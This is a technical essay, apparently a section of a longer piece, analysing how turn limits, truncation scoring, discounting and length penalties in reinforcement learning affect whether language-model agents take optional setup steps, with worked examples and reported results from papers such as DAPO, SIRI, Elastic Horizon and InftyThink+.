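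Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's method. Its users complained that it shuffled pieces in won endgames. A 2020 release introduced a "moves left head", an extra neural network output that predicts how much longer the game will last (Lc0, 2020). The developers hoped it would steer the search towards shorter wins and help generate training games that would teach later networks not to shuffle. Haque (2021) confirms in *Road to Perfection* that the original AlphaZero lacked this feature.

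The reward may not be the whole explanation for Leela's slow endgames. In the chess forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a contributor blames the reward and argues that Leela would learn to mate sooner if quick wins scored more points. In another thread, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a contributor notes that another program, Komodo MCTS, was also slow, and that its developers blamed the combination of tree search and endgame tablebases (stored solutions to positions with few pieces). Another reply points out that some tablebases don't give the true distance to checkmate. These are only forum posts, but the objection is reasonable. It is also partly compatible with the first explanation, because a tablebase that marks two moves as winning without showing which is faster creates the same kind of tie.

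Developers have also built speed into the training target. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) adapts AlphaZero to Go problems in which White must make a group of stones safe. The network estimates the chance of winning within 1 move, within 2 moves, and so on up to 30. A win on move 12 counts as a success for limits of 12 or more and as a failure for shorter ones. During self-play, the program adjusts the limit it has to meet, so the search favours quicker wins.

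All these programs search ahead, which a language model usually doesn't do when it writes its next token, so we can't infer from them how often a trained model would take longer than it needs to. They do show that a program rewarded only for the result can play well without hurrying.

*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) reports that slack moves occasionally erode a winning advantage until the result changes. In that case the slow route is less likely to succeed, so the undiscounted objective penalises it. If each wasted turn had a 1 per cent chance of spoiling a task, 12 wasted turns would reduce a success rate of 0.60 to about 0.53. A discount of 0.99 per turn would reduce the expected return by the same proportion, but here the loss comes from the lower success rate, with no discounting (γ = 1).

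## Adding the cost of token budgets and turn limits

At γ = 1, extra turns lower the expected return only if they make success less likely. Turns that do no harm in themselves can still have this effect if the length of an attempt is limited. An agent that reaches its *turn limit* or *token budget* before finishing has to stop, and this *truncation* usually means it gets no reward.

### The price of one more turn

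Let p be an attempt's chance of success if it has all the time it needs, and c the chance that it hits the limit first. If truncated attempts earn 0, and truncation is independent of whether the attempt would have succeeded, the expected return is

p·(1 − c)

If extra steps raise the probability of truncation, c, by Δc but leave p unchanged, they lower the return by p·Δc, where p is the expected reward lost when truncation occurs.

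Adding one turn to every attempt truncates only those that would otherwise have finished on the last turn allowed. If hardly any attempts finish on that turn, the extra turn barely lowers the expected reward.

*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports attempt lengths for agents trained on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as shopping and email. At training step 100, the median successful attempt took 14 turns, but one in ten took more than 37. Under a 50-turn limit, wasting 13 turns at the start of every attempt would push about a tenth of these successes over the limit. Wasting 36 turns would push about half over, so each of the additional 23 turns would, on average, eliminate more than twice as many successes as each of the first 13.

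In the running example, setup takes 12 extra turns and raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.66. Suppose a 60-turn limit truncates 1 per cent of direct attempts and 8 per cent of attempts that begin with setup. Suppose also that a 40-turn limit truncates 5 per cent and 25 per cent, respectively.

| Turn limit | Direct: truncated | Direct: return | Setup: truncated | Setup: return | Higher return |
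|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.600 | 0% | 0.660 | setup |
| 60 | 1% | 0.594 | 8% | 0.607 | setup |
| 40 | 5% | 0.570 | 25% | 0.495 | direct |

With a limit of 60 turns, the better success rate from setup adds 0.06 × 0.99 = 0.059 to the expected reward and the extra truncation subtracts 0.66 × 0.07 = 0.046, so setup is still worthwhile. With a limit of 40 turns, the gain is 0.057 and the loss is 0.132, so setup is no longer worthwhile, even though the task and the agent's skill are the same.

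A discount can produce the same results. Over the 12 turns, the 60-turn limit has the same effect as γ = 0.994 per turn, and the 40-turn limit has the same effect as γ = 0.980. These values lie on either side of the break-even value of 0.992. But no single γ can reproduce the effect of a limit for every task, because a discount is equivalent to a constant risk of interruption on every turn, whereas a limit carries no risk until the last turn and then ends the episode. Neither limit here would affect a task that takes 5 turns, even with 12 turns of setup added.

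In practice, truncation probably isn't independent of success, because attempts that run long have often gone wrong. A limit then reduces the return by less. If truncated attempts would have succeeded only half as often as the average for their route, the return under the 40-turn limit would be 0.578 for setup and 0.585 for the direct route. Setup would still have the lower return, but by less than 0.01 instead of 0.075.

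### How to score an unfinished attempt

The analysis above assumes that a truncated attempt earns zero reward. Developers can instead give truncated attempts a negative reward, leave them out of the update, or apply a penalty that grows as an attempt nears the limit. This choice can change which route training favours.

The simplest choice is to give zero reward to an attempt that is cut off at the limit. Zhang, Meng and colleagues do this for agents, and *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does it for mathematical reasoning, where an answer counts only if it appears before the limit. Some developers give −1 for failure instead of 0. With group-based training, this makes no difference if truncated attempts and wrong answers score the same, because the advantages are the same either way.

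If truncation scores worse than a wrong answer, an agent that expects to run out of time scores better by submitting an answer it expects to be wrong than by continuing to work. This puts more pressure on the agent to finish than the lost chance of success would justify.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) brought wider attention to these choices in *DAPO*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with rewards of 1 and −1, and at first penalized truncated answers. They argue that this adds noise, since sound reasoning may lose reward only because it is long. They then tried *overlong filtering*, which leaves truncated answers out of the update. Training became more stable and accuracy rose.

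Their later rule, *soft overlong punishment*, adds a length term to the reward for correctness. For an answer of length |y| it is

- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- −1, if |y| > L_max

with L_max = 20,480 tokens and L_cache = 4,096. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens, four-fifths of the way to the limit, and grows steadily to −1. A correct answer that only just fits earns 1 − 1 = 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong one.

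At 500 tokens a turn, the average attempt with setup takes 16,000 tokens, which stays just below the threshold for this penalty. An attempt that ran five turns longer would lose about 0.52. Once the penalty applies, each further turn lowers the reward by 0.122. Right and wrong answers differ in reward by 2, so a further turn must raise the chance of success by 0.061 to be worth taking. The entire benefit of setup, 0.06, is slightly too small to justify one such turn.

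The published ablation adds the changes one after another and measures accuracy on the 2024 AIME. The basic method scored 30 per cent, and overlong filtering raised this to 36. A change to the limits on each update raised it to 38, the soft penalty to 41, and two further changes to 50. Handling of long answers accounts for 9 of the 20 points gained, though each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added. The competition has only 30 problems, so the soft penalty's 3 points amount to about one problem. The evidence for filtering is stronger, but neither result shows how the same rules would affect an agent choosing whether to prepare.

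### What exclusion does to the choice of route

Leaving truncated attempts out of the update removes most of the cost of time. Suppose a policy chooses setup with probability q, and let f and f′ be the shares of direct and setup attempts that finish within the limit. If the average reward also comes from finished attempts only, the expected push on the log-odds of choosing setup is

q(1 − q)·(p′ − p)·f·f′/F

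where F is the share of all attempts that finish. (This leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't affect the direction.) Every factor except p′ − p is positive. Truncation can slow the learning down, but training still moves towards whichever route succeeds more often among finished attempts.

At the 40-turn limit with q = 0.5, excluding truncated attempts from both the update and the group average pushes the policy towards setup by about 0.013. Giving them zero reward instead pushes it towards the direct route by 0.019. If truncated attempts are excluded from the update but still count as zeros in the group average, the push towards setup is about 0.008, because the lower average favours routes that finish more often. Setup is therefore still penalised slightly for taking longer. The policy also learns nothing from the quarter of setup attempts that are truncated.

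Excluding unfinished attempts therefore trains the policy to maximise its success rate among finished attempts rather than among all attempts made under the limit. If users also imposed a 40-turn limit, a policy that had learned to prefer setup under that limit would succeed 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the direct route.

Leaving truncated attempts out of the update can even reward running past the limit, because a truncated attempt has no effect, whereas a wrong answer lowers the probability of the actions that led to it. If truncated attempts would have succeeded half as often as average, the finished ones would have success rates of 0.77 for setup and 0.62 for the direct route. This makes setup look much better than it is, because failures that run past the limit aren't counted.

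### Recipes from 2026

In 2026, agent developers have put much of their effort into raising the limit. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training search agents, uses a larger context budget, partly because truncation can stop an attempt before the agent has gathered enough evidence or given an answer, leaving the policy without feedback on the outcome. It also adds a bounded bonus for tool calls, but only in attempts whose answer earned some reward. Extra calls can therefore increase the reward in those attempts, whereas a time penalty would reduce it.

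*Long-MDR* (2026) starts training research agents with a small turn limit and raises it to 75 as they improve, on the grounds that additional turns mostly lengthen failed attempts while the policy is weak. In a trial with the limit fixed at 75 from the start, validation results declined during training. That trial minimised a separate loss called OPD (probably on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from another model's assessment of its outputs), so it is only indirect evidence about training on outcomes. *KLong* (2026) similarly raises the time limit in successive stages of reinforcement learning.

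A rising turn limit penalizes slow methods more early in training than later. A policy that settled on quick methods under the small limit might keep them if slower ones succeed no more often. Someone who looked only at the final 75-turn setting would miss this effect.

### Knowing how much time is left

An agent can ration its turns only if it can tell how many remain. Suppose half the training tasks have a 60-turn limit and half have a 40-turn limit. An agent that can tell which limit applies can use setup when the limit is 60 and go directly when it is 40, for an average return of 0.589. An agent that can't tell must use the same approach on every task. Going directly earns an average of 0.582 and setup earns 0.551, so the agent learns to skip setup even when it has 60 turns.

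*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) argues that if the limit is a real part of the task, the agent's input should include the time remaining, because two situations that look identical have different values when one is closer to the end. If the limit exists only for convenience during training, the paper recommends treating truncation as an interruption and crediting the attempt with the return the critic predicts it would have gone on to earn. An attempt stopped at turn 40 with a predicted return of 0.66 would receive 0.66 instead of 0, and with an accurate critic there would be no penalty for reaching the limit. GRPO has no critic, so the closest it can come is to exclude truncated attempts.

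A language model's context usually includes its earlier output, so the model can roughly estimate how many tokens or turns it has used. It can't determine the limit unless the input states it. This may not matter much if the limit is fixed, because training can teach the policy to finish at about the right length without representing the limit. If the limit varies between tasks or over training, the learned length will often be wrong.

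How a system manages its context also affects whether the agent can tell how many turns it has used. *LexiHorizon* keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the recent tool outputs in full, so the agent can still count its turns. If a system deleted whole turns to save space, the agent couldn't tell how many had passed.

Developers can also tell an agent its budget. Zhang, Meng and colleagues describe a method called BATS that inserts the remaining budget into the prompt while the agent works. Its developers had found that an ordinary agent stopped improving at a budget of 100 tool calls and didn't make use of a larger one.

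### Changing the limit during training

The experiments in *Elastic Horizon* come close to isolating the effect of a turn limit because the discount is 1, there is no penalty for departing from a reference model, success earns 1, and failure and truncation both earn 0. Zhang, Meng and colleagues first trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on AppWorld with fixed limits between 10 and 80 turns. The share of tasks on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded rose from about 17 per cent with a 10-turn limit to about 60 per cent with 30 turns, then stayed roughly level up to 60 turns. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly over several turns, results were roughly level between 20 and 50 turns.

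The plateau is what the cut-off cost predicts. Once nearly all useful attempts fit, raising the limit further recovers almost no lost reward.

Their own method adjusts the limit during training. It records the lengths of the last 100 successful attempts, finds the length that 90 per cent of them stay within, adds 10 turns of headroom, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards the result. It can lower the limit as well as raise it. The comparison includes two schedules that only raise it: TTI, which goes up in stages from 15 to 50 turns, and ScalingInter, which rises steadily from 10 to 50. These are average success rates over eight attempts per task, in per cent:

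| Limit during training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| TTI | 37.3 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| ScalingInter | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

On AppWorld, a fixed limit of 50 turns scores more than 9 points higher than one of 15 at both model sizes, as expected if the shorter limit cuts off useful work. On BFCL, the longer limit does worse. Truncation can't explain that, because any attempt that fits in 15 turns also fits in 50, so a perfect learner would do at least as well with the longer limit. The longer limit must have made learning harder, and Zhang, Meng and colleagues report unstable training in the 7B run.

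The advantage of the adaptive method is less certain. Across three random seeds, the 7B AppWorld results vary by 2 to 3 points, about as much as the gap between Elastic Horizon and TTI, and the 14B results come from single runs. Results also rise and fall sharply as the headroom increases: 12.1 per cent with 5 turns, 39.5 with 10, 25.9 with 15 and 33.1 with 20. The paper describes these gaps as comparable to the spread between seeds, but most of them are several times larger. I would be cautious about reading much into any one setting, though the plateau rests on a series of runs.

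In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) study why giving a model more room to act should make learning harder. They built tasks that need the same rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions a solution takes, such as Sudoku puzzles with different numbers of empty cells. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, which they attributed to the difficulty of finding successful attempts and of working out which actions deserved credit.

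Kim and colleagues shortened the sequence by letting the agent combine several moves into one action or by dividing the goal into subgoals. This made training more stable on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained this way also did better on tasks longer than any they had trained on. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary, reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. According to labindex's *horizon length*, another summary, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which is small by current standards.

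These difficulties arise in learning, since the return for a solved puzzle doesn't depend on its length. *h1* (2025) derives a similar result in a simplified model where every step must be correct. Training directly on the longest tasks with only a final reward needs exponentially larger batches of attempts as tasks get longer, and starting with short tasks avoids this. In both studies, however, the extra steps are required. An agent deciding whether to add optional setup to a task it can already solve still gets rewards from the direct route, so its training needn't collapse.

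Learning on short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones, either. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25 per cent of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. The model learned from worked examples instead of rewards, so the result weakens the case for expecting transfer but doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues.

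A generous limit can also let an agent waste turns. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained agents on Sudoku puzzles with a reward only for the final result. On puzzles that need at least 15 turns, an agent trained with GRPO took more unnecessary turns as training progressed, while one trained with the paper's own method stayed near the minimum. The GRPO agent also sampled its actions more randomly during training, which could account for some of the difference.

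*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found a comparable pattern in command-line agents. Agents trained at the shortest horizon, 4K, gave up too early, and those trained at 16K often carried on too long. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds of interaction, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to establish that the success rates differ. The failed 16K attempts on another task are more informative. The agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script or repeated the same correction.

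*SIRI* uses truncation deliberately to remove such excess. Wen and colleagues vary the token cap smoothly between 16,384 and 8,192 and back over 640 training steps, so that at step t it is

L = 12,288 + 4,096·cos(2πt/640)

When the cap falls, a group of attempts at the same problem may contain one correct answer that fits and another that doesn't. The short one earns 1 and the long one 0, so the update favours shorter answers without any explicit length penalty. A group in which every correct answer is too long has no effect on the update. When the cap rises again, longer reasoning can earn reward if it helps.

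After three cycles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had improved on the 2024 AIME while writing less. It started at 28.2 per cent with an average of 12,333 tokens. At the end of the last compression phase it scored 40.4 per cent with 7,093 tokens, and after the final expansion 43.6 per cent with 10,049. (The abstract gives the reduction in tokens as 46.9 per cent. The 2024 figures work out at 42.5, and 46.9 fits the 2025 competition.)

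Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from reinforcement learning in general. A comparison model trained with one compression stage at 8K and one expansion stage at 16K reached 42.8 per cent with 10,453 tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on this simpler schedule scored slightly higher than the expanded *SIRI* model, 57.6 to 57.1 per cent, but used about 1,400 more tokens per answer. The compressed 7B *SIRI* model scored 56.1 per cent with 6,122 tokens, so the evidence that alternating caps shortens answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

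Wen and colleagues tested both versions with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The expanded version used the extra room to gain 3 points, but the compressed 1.5B model still averaged about 7,000 tokens. It had apparently learned to write short answers under the tighter cap and kept doing so under the looser one.

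## Adding the cost of discounts and length penalties

A turn limit doesn't reduce the reward for an attempt that finishes in time. Some developers want attempts to be short even when the limit allows longer ones, because tokens use computing time and turns keep the user waiting. They discount the reward so that a later success earns less, or subtract a penalty for every step.

### Ways to charge for length

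Write K for the number of tokens in an attempt. The simplest charge subtracts a fixed amount c per token, so a success earns 1 − cK and a failure earns −cK. In the running example, the expected returns are

- direct route: 0.60 − 10,000c
- setup first: 0.66 − 16,000c

Both routes return 0.50 at c = 0.00001. At c = 0.00002, which a developer might also consider a light penalty, the setup route would return 0.06 less than the other.

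If the length penalty applies only to successes, a success still earns 1 − cK but a failure earns 0. The break-even penalty c rises to about 0.000013, because more than a third of attempts fail and are no longer penalized. A discount also reduces the reward only for successes, and the break-even formula given earlier gives a γ of about 0.999984 per token.

A *relative penalty* compares an attempt with other attempts at the same prompt. In one version, the shortest correct attempt receives no penalty, the longest receives a penalty of α, and the rest are penalized in proportion to how much longer they are than the shortest. If a group contains successes with and without setup, setup is worthwhile only when α is below about 0.09. The threshold would be the same if setup took 60 extra tokens instead of 6,000, because the formula divides by the spread of lengths. If every success in the group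 used setup, none would be penalized for the 6,000 tokens. The penalty for setup therefore depends on the policy's other attempts at the prompt. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't penalize hard prompts, where every correct attempt is long, more than easy ones.

A *target length* penalises distance from a chosen number of tokens. With a target of 10,000, the penalty applies to the 6,000 extra tokens that setup uses. With a target of 16,000, an agent that had solved the task in 10,000 would gain by adding 6,000 tokens of padding. A target therefore penalises extra tokens only after an attempt has exceeded it.

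| Form | Success after K tokens | Failure | Break-even in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on every attempt | 1 − cK | −cK | c = 0.00001 |
| Charge on successes | 1 − cK | 0 | c = 0.000013 |
| Discount | γ^K | 0 | γ = 0.999984 |
| Relative to the group | 1 − α·(K − K_min)/(K_max − K_min) | 0 | α = 0.09 |
| Target of 10,000 tokens | 1 − a × (distance from target) | 0 | a = 0.000015 |

### When a charge per step matches a discount

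When (1 − γ)K is small, γ^K is close to 1 − (1 − γ)K, so discounting is almost the same as subtracting 1 − γ per token from the reward for a success. At the break-even discount in the example, (1 − γ)K is 0.25 for the setup route. A success there has a value of 0.75 under the approximation and 0.78 exactly. That is why the break-even values of c and 1 − γ differ (0.000013 and 0.000016, respectively).

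*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a small per-step penalty as equivalent to discounting. The match can be exact, but only if failures are penalized in a particular way. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 − γ on every step until it succeeds, and no other reward, and that these penalties are themselves discounted. The total penalty is then 1 − γ^K for a success after K steps, and 1 for a failed attempt that is penalized forever. Both returns are exactly 1 lower than with a discounted terminal reward, so the two objectives rank policies identically.

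In actual training, a failed attempt incurs no further penalty once it ends, so penalizing every attempt can make giving up better than trying. This is the problem with per-token penalties noted earlier. At c = 0.00001, starting the direct route is better than giving up only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent, and starting the 16,000-token route is better only if its chance is above 16 per cent.

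Penalizing length only in correct answers avoids this problem, as long as a correct answer still receives a positive reward. With a fixed penalty of 0.00001 per token, the reward reaches zero at 100,000 tokens, and longer correct answers score worse than wrong ones unless the developer sets a minimum reward. A discounted reward gets very small but never falls below zero.

If two policies succeed equally often and equally fast, but one abandons hopeless attempts sooner, a length penalty on every attempt scores that policy higher, while a discount scores them the same. The penalty is arguably closer to what someone paying for the computing wants.

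### A discount close to 1

The main theoretical result of Ayoub and colleagues concerns discounts very close to 1. Let p be a policy's success rate, L the average number of steps in its successful attempts, and ε = 1 − γ. They show that the expected discounted return is

p·(1 − ε(L − 1)) + remainder

where the size of the remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², and H is the maximum length. As ε shrinks, the length term shrinks with it, and the remainder shrinks faster still. Any gap in success rates therefore ends up larger than any difference in length. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L has the higher return.

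The Blackwell-optimal policies discussed earlier therefore have the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts on average. The proof that such a policy exists requires the set of policies to be finite. A network with adjustable weights can represent infinitely many policies, but if it always picks its most probable token, only finitely many behaviours are possible. Ayoub and colleagues apply the result to those behaviours.

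Three policies illustrate the danger of a lower discount factor. Two always succeed, one slightly faster than the other, and the third finishes sooner but sometimes fails. If the faster reliable policy takes 3.1 steps on average, and the unreliable one takes 2 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the unreliable policy has the highest return once γ falls below about 0.908. Above that value, the faster reliable policy does.

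How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Keeping the setup in the running example requires γ above 0.999984 per token. A setup of the same length that raised success from 0.600 to 0.601 would require about 0.9999997. For any finite collection of tasks, some γ below 1 works for all of them, but the task with the narrowest margin determines how close to 1 it must be. Ayoub and colleagues also prove a general bound on the required γ. The bound depends on the number of states, and every possible text counts as a state, so it is too close to 1 to help in choosing a value.

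The theorem shows that discounting need not reduce accuracy, but a particular discount still might, so in practice the paper recommends lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall.

### Shorter answers on mathematics problems

In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues gave a correct answer a reward of γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and did not discount a separate reward for formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

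They also used a penalty to keep the policy close to a regularly updated reference model, because a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Where necessary, they adjusted the number of attempts so that the discounted runs, which produced shorter answers, used about as many tokens as the undiscounted ones.

They trained four models with GRPO. The GSM8K and MATH results are averaged over three training seeds with ten evaluation seeds each, and the other results are averaged over five evaluation seeds. Accuracy is in per cent.

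| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
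| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH changed by less than 0.3 points. The theorem does not predict the gains of about ten points on AMC. Maximizing an undiscounted objective already maximizes accuracy, so a discounted optimum can match that accuracy but not exceed it. Shorter answers may have been easier to learn from, or the gain may be partly chance, since AMC test sets usually have only 40 problems and ten points is four of them.

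The close match in accuracy is also partly due to how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several discounts for each model and dataset, kept those whose training accuracy equalled or exceeded the undiscounted run's, and reported the one with the shortest answers. They measured the accuracy in the table separately, so this selection didn't guarantee a match, but it did exclude discounts that lowered accuracy in training.

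In a separate series of experiments on GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting (a lower γ) reliably shortened the answers but sometimes reduced accuracy, as the theory of Ayoub and colleagues predicts.

Even a weak discount strongly affects training when the dataset is easy. When every attempt in a group is correct, the discounted correctness rewards differ only because the attempts differ in length. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales a tiny difference up to the size of a large one. A model that gets 91 per cent of problems right will produce many such groups, and if formatting is also uniform, they train the model only to write shorter answers.

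These tasks are short, with the longest average answer in the table under 1,300 tokens, and each problem has one answer that a program can check. The model has no tools to build or environment to prepare, so it has little opportunity for the kind of setup in the running example.

### Agents that pay by the turn

When OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the team video game Dota 2 in 2018, it lightened the discount during training by raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. At about 7.5 actions a second, this lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to about five minutes. A reward five minutes away then kept about half its value, up from about 1 per cent. The agent also earned rewards during the game, for instance for gold and kills, so it had something to learn from while the horizon was short. A heavy early discount would be much less useful for an agent with only a terminal reward.

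Ayoub and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse order for reasoning models, first allowing long attempts so the model can discover how to solve problems, then shortening those attempts in a later stage. This order seems safer if setup is hard to find, because a policy has to discover a behaviour before it can keep it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a web-research agent that takes 23 reasoning steps per task on average. Its training rewards the final outcome, but step i of a correct trajectory with T steps receives

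r·γ^(T−i)

where r is the outcome reward. This is the same weighting as in the standard discounted update, so the first step gets the least. With γ = 0.995, for example, the first step would receive 90 per cent of r in a 23-step attempt and 78 per cent in a 50-step one. Preparation usually happens early, so in a long attempt it gets less credit than the steps it made possible.

Moonshot AI gives neither its value of γ nor a comparison without the decay, so the decay's effect on this agent is unknown. In a loosely relevant early experiment, a version of the agent that could discard unneeded documents from its context used 30 per cent more iterations and performed better. If the decay was already in use, it didn't stop the policy from taking useful extra steps.

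*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with γ = 0.995 and does make the comparison. Its 30-billion-parameter agent also searches the web, but after each turn it keeps only the question, a running report of its findings, and the latest action and result. The researchers capped training at 32 turns.

The discounted agent averaged 18.04 turns, and one trained with the ordinary version of the algorithm averaged 19.13. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.1 per cent with the discount and 48.3 without. The discounted version also drops under 1 per cent of the training samples to even out batches, which probably makes little difference. Most of the advantage comes from two benchmarks, Xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA, where the discounted agent led by 4.0 and 1.9 points. On BrowseComp, which Chen and colleagues call the most interaction-intensive of the six, the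 discounted agent scored 37.3 per cent and the other scored 38.3. One would expect a loss there if the discount removed useful searches, but a one-point difference is too small to show whether it did, since the discounted result alone has a reported margin of 0.7.

At γ = 0.995, an extra turn is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least 0.5% in relative terms. A discount this mild should remove only turns that barely improve the chance of success, and saving about one turn in nineteen is consistent with that.

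In the running example, setup is still the better route with a per-turn discount of 0.995, but the gap between the routes falls from 0.06 to 0.019. An agent would then have to try each route about 950 times, instead of about 130, before the gap was as large as its standard error. A discount can therefore make setup's advantage much harder to detect during training without eliminating it.

The agent could also continue for many turns when a task required it. With the cap raised to 2,048 turns at test time, it used an average of 80.1 turns on 200 BrowseComp questions. Chen and colleagues report its accuracy as 42.5 per cent in one place and 50.1 per cent in another, compared with 15.2 per cent at the training cap of 32 turns. Under the training discount, the first step of an 80-turn success would have received only about two-thirds of the full reward. The discount evidently didn't teach the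 agent to stop after a small, fixed number of turns. An agent trained without the discount might have continued longer, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Paying by the round

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, charge for larger units. Their model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and starts a new round with only the question and the summary in view. It decides for itself when to stop and answer. A correct answer after n rounds earns

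1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

where φ, the maximum number of rounds, is 5 in the main experiments. A wrong answer earns 0. They compared this quadratic decay with a linear one and a logarithmic one, and the three formulas give a correct answer these rewards:

| Rounds used | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
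| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Under the quadratic rule, a second round is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 4 per cent of its current value. The threshold is 25 per cent under the linear rule and 36 per cent under the logarithmic rule. All three rules penalize later rounds heavily. If a round holds about 6,000 tokens, the direct route in the running example takes two rounds and setup takes three, so the direct route has the higher return even under the quadratic rule, at 0.576 compared with 0.554.

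The quadratic decay roughly halved the amount of reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it also lowered accuracy. Across four benchmarks, training on correctness alone gave an average accuracy of 53.96 per cent with 20,020 tokens, and adding the decay gave 50.58 per cent with 10,660. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 on the harder 2024 AIME. A 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 points on average. Both models still did better than before reinforcement learning.

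Multiplying the two rewards can still teach a model to finish early and be less accurate, although Yan and colleagues say it prevents this because a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. The rule ensures that a quick wrong answer never beats a slow correct one in a single attempt, but training maximizes expected reward, which can rise with shorter attempts even if fewer of them succeed. Dropping from three rounds to one raises the expected quadratic reward as long as the policy keeps at least 84 per cent of its successes. Under the linear decay, it has to keep only 60 per cent.

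With the linear and logarithmic decays, accuracy improved at first and then became unstable. Late in training, the linear version collapsed on all three mathematics benchmarks, and the logarithmic version clearly declined on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have led the policy to stop before it had reasoned enough. This is plausible, but the strength of the pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the logarithmic decay is harsher than the linear one at every round after the first, yet the linear version collapsed more broadly. Some of the damage may therefore come from unstable learning, and repeated runs of each version would help separate the two causes.

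### Padding or useful setup

The tokens that Ayoub and colleagues removed on GSM8K and MATH look like padding, since accuracy hardly changed without them. Their selection rule was designed to find the strongest discount that left accuracy nearly unchanged, so the result shows that trained models write a good deal of padding and that a discount can remove it. It can't show that a discount chosen differently would remove only padding. The turn that Chen and colleagues saved also looks mostly like waste, except possibly on BrowseComp.

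*InftyThink+* provides the clearest evidence of useful work being lost. The run trained on correctness alone shows that the model could be more accurate, but the length penalty trained it to give shorter, less accurate responses. The loss was greatest on the AIME, where extra rounds help most. The penalty surely removed some padding too, because halving the tokens reduced accuracy by far less than half.

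None of these experiments isolates setup from work on the problem itself. A reasoning model that works through another line of argument is already solving the problem, and a research agent's early searches often turn up part of the answer. In the running example, the first 12 turns produce no part of the solution and help only later. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of step, but training may affect them differently. When a policy shortens its reasoning a little, the effect on accuracy is visible immediately, whereas setup may be worthless unless the agent completes it.

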